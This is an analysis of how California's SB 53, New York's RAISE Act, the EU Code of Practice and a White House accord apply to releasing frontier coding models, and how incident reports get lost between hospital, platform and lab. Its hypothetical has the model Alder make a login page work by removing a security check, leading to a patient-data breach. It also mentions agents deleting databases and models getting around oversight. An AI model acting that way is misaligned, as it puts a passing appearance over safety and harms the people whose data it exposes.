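New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act is closely modeled on California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A lab that faces uncertain cases under California's law will probably face similar ones in New York.

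For incidents, the main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services will also be able to write and enforce further rules. The department could therefore settle some questions that the act leaves open. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the act before the amendments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says that private parties have no right to sue under the act.

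The federal government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

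The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force agreed on four deadlines with the companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but that the accord has no penalties for being late. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines are calendar dates, so a lab could release a model the day before its auditor starts work without missing any of them.

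Outside auditors could provide some of the independent checking that critics say California's law lacks, but each company hires its own auditors, and the accord is not binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules.

### Three releases under these rules

Suppose the lab behind the invented model Alder trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, earns over $500 million a year and has signed the EU's Code. The lab gives Alder to 20 partners in March, opens a public preview in April, and makes the model generally available through a coding platform in May. Some users at every stage are in the EU.

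| Stage | California: is a public transparency report due? | EU: is a Model Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 partners who only test the model | Probably not | Unsettled |
| 20 partners who also use it for their own work | Unsettled | Probably |
| Opt-in public preview | Yes | Yes |
| GA through a coding platform, same model | No new report | An update, if the new use changes the risks materially |
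| GA as the first release | Yes | Yes |

#### Twenty partners

If the partners only attack Alder's safeguards and report what they find, they are evaluating the model, so California's exception probably applies. It is much less clear whether it applies if they also use Alder to write software they sell. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview combined evaluation and ordinary use in this way, testing the safeguards on partners' normal work.

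The California Legislature did not specify whose purpose counts, or how to decide which of two purposes is primary. A court might consider whether partners pay, whether they must give feedback and whether they may use the output in products. Until this is settled, a cautious lab would publish its report when the first partner gets access. The law requires only summaries, so the lab could leave some results for a longer card at general availability.

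In the EU, supplying a model to one customer may count as placing it on the market, since the Commission's examples include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. The lab could argue that a free trial with researchers is still research or prototyping, but that would be harder to argue for partners who pay and use Alder commercially. If the lab admitted no EU partners, it could postpone the question until April.

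Anonymous trials, in which the public tests a model under a code name, raise a similar problem. Publishing a report about the model on the lab's own website would reveal who made it. To avoid having to publish one, the lab would have to argue that the trial was mainly for evaluation, even if thousands of programmers were using the model for their daily work.

#### An opt-in public preview

California's definition applies once any eligible customer can use Alder for ordinary work, even if the model is free or customers have accepted that it is unfinished.

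A lab whose terms restrict customers to evaluation and testing, as Google Cloud's default preview terms do, could still claim that everyone in a public preview is there to evaluate the model. This claim is weak if the lab knows that customers rely on the preview for real work, and accepting it would let a lab avoid the duty by adding a clause to its contract. But the wording of the law does not clearly rule the argument out.

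#### GA through a coding platform

If Alder has not changed since the preview, its move to general availability does not require a new report in California, because the lab already deployed the model in April.

The lab has to publish again if it has "substantially modified" Alder. Its safety framework must describe how it decides whether a change counts, so two labs could treat the same change differently. New weights that make the model much better at hacking should qualify, but a new classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 might not, although it can greatly affect what programmers can do.

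The EU's Code gives more weight to the platform. In May, Alder gains a command shell, access to private code and perhaps hundreds of thousands of new users. The lab must update its Model Report if these changes undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. To judge whether they do, it will need to know a good deal about the platform's product.

Coding platforms sometimes make a model generally available on its first day. The lab then has to publish a report by that day, but isn't required to publish it earlier. Under GitHub's default enablement, developers could start using the model before their administrator has opened the report.

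### Who is responsible for what

Lawmakers have put most of these duties on the lab, but a fault in a coding tool may depend on decisions by several other parties.

| Party | What it decides | Duties under these rules | What it may know about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Release date, training, safeguards | Publishes reports and notifies authorities | Its own logs, if its contracts let it keep any |
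| Platform | System prompt, tools, plans and default settings | Usually none for a lab's model | Product logs, for some surfaces and periods |
| Administrator | Whether staff may use the model | None | Complaints from staff |
| Developer | The task, the agent's permissions, whether to run the code | None | The prompt, the answer and the damage |

The developer usually has the best evidence but is not required to report it. That duty falls on the lab, which may have no evidence.

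#### The lab

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, assigns responsibilities to two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk there. A serious incident that affects both California and the EU could therefore require reports from two companies to two governments, with different deadlines.

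The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed outside the company. It also covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they get around human oversight. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for severe risks, and that framework can go further than the law requires.

#### The platform

A company that puts another lab's model into a product does not normally take on the lab's duties. In the EU, the lab remains responsible unless it has explicitly excluded distribution there, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that brings the model into the EU despite that exclusion might have to take on the duties.

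A platform can also become responsible for a model by modifying it, but only in exceptional cases. If the company does not know how much computing went into the original model, and that model poses systemic risk, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations used for the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, so GitHub's Raptor mini would probably fall below the threshold.

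Platforms write their own rules for everything else. GitHub, for instance, hosts Kimi K2.7 Code itself but leaves customers to evaluate the model before they enable it. If the model caused a serious incident in Copilot, its developer, Moonshot AI, would have no prompts to examine, and GitHub, which might have some, did not train the model.

#### Administrators and developers

According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the RAISE Act does not treat ordinary users, or companies that only use AI, as a separate regulated class. California's reporting duties likewise apply to the companies that train frontier models. An administrator who enables a model agrees to the platform's terms, such as data retention for Fable 5, but neither law requires the administrator to report the model's faults.

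Under SB 53, a customer who suffers a loss keeps its remedies under contract and ordinary law but cannot collect the statute's penalties. Several parties might share the blame. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the lab may have trained it badly, the platform may have given it a dangerous tool, and the developer may have turned off the sandbox.

### How an incident report gets lost

Suppose a programmer at a European hospital uses the coding platform to ask Alder to repair a broken login page. Alder makes the page work by removing a security check. Weeks later, an intruder exploits the missing check to copy patients' records. If this is a serious cybersecurity breach, the lab has five days to report it after learning that Alder was involved, but that information may have to pass from the hospital through the coding platform before it reaches the lab.

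1. **The programmer** finds the missing check. Her own name is on the change, so the hospital may record a human error and never mention Alder.
2. **The administrator** has a contract with the platform, not the lab, and sends the platform a support ticket.
3. **The platform** has to work out whether the fault came from the model, the system prompt or a tool. If the conversation took place in an editor, it may not have kept a copy.
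4. **The cloud host** may be the platform's usual contact for problems with Alder. Its engineers see that the servers worked normally and close the case.
5. **The lab** receives a short description, if anything. Under a zero-retention agreement, it has no record of the conversation either.

The lab's five-day deadline starts only at the last step, when the lab learns of the incident. If the report is lost before then, the lab has not missed a deadline. The hospital would probably have to report the breach under data protection law, but that report would go to a different authority and might not name the model. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes the duty on model providers from the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, which would probably not cover an ordinary coding assistant.

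Under OpenAI's framework, a genuine incident report might not reach the company if a user sends it to a coding platform. OpenAI expects to detect incidents through automated monitoring, employees, feedback from users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its own services. The framework does not list coding platforms or cloud hosts as sources. A programmer could fill in OpenAI's public reporting form, but someone using Copilot would more naturally complain to GitHub. OpenAI may well cover this in private contracts with its partners, which outsiders cannot check.

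The EU's Code is meant to prevent such losses. A lab that signs it must look for incidents in news reports, social media and research, and tell platforms and users about any direct channel for reporting incidents, but platforms do not have to use the channel. It would help more if a contract required the platform to forward serious complaints within a day, with the prompt and the answer if the customer agreed.

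Missing data also make an incident harder to explain. The lab's final report needs a root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that this evidence is often scattered and may have been overwritten before the provider hears of the incident. Customers ask for zero retention to protect their code, but this can leave the lab unable to investigate. Anthropic's 30-day retention for Fable 5 would preserve the evidence of a fault noticed quickly, but not of one that stayed hidden for three months.

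New York's governor anticipated part of the problem in her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. She wrote that if an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the lab may describe the limits of its knowledge in an incident report. This is fair to the lab, but it does not require the other company to supply the missing information.

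Reports can also stall inside a lab. OpenAI's staff first investigate a possible incident, then determine whether the law requires a report. Where these laws' deadlines don't apply, a lab may take much longer. For example, OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach to tell Australian officials. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that expects a lawsuit may still hesitate to report an incident.

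### Whether preview labels delay disclosure

There is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro's release label delayed disclosure. Google gave the label as its reason for not publishing a model card, and published one when the label changed. It tied the full technical report to general availability, which came twelve weeks after the public first got access. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) describes this as Google's policy and contrasts it with its rivals' practice.

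Companies have also published safety documentation late, or not at all, for releases without a preview label. According to CCStartup, Gemini 2.0 Flash still had no model card in April 2025, although it was no longer experimental. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing a system card, and it declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Disclosure can also be prompt for a preview. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the preview in November 2025 (Willison, 2025).

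Today, a lab that withheld all documentation of a frontier model because the model was "experimental" would probably break California's law if the public could use it. In the EU, the lab would have to give the AI Office at least an interim report. A limited preview still leaves more room for delay, because the lab can argue that its partners are evaluating the model. Whether that is true depends on what the partners do with the model, which an outsider cannot tell from an announcement about "trusted partners."

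Labs can still delay the details. A short card with summaries of catastrophic risks may meet California's requirements on the first day of a preview, while the full evaluations arrive at general availability or later. Those evaluations may be more useful to most programmers, since they are more likely to cover false refusals, mistakes in long coding tasks and differences from the previous model. None of these rules sets a date for publishing the full evaluations.
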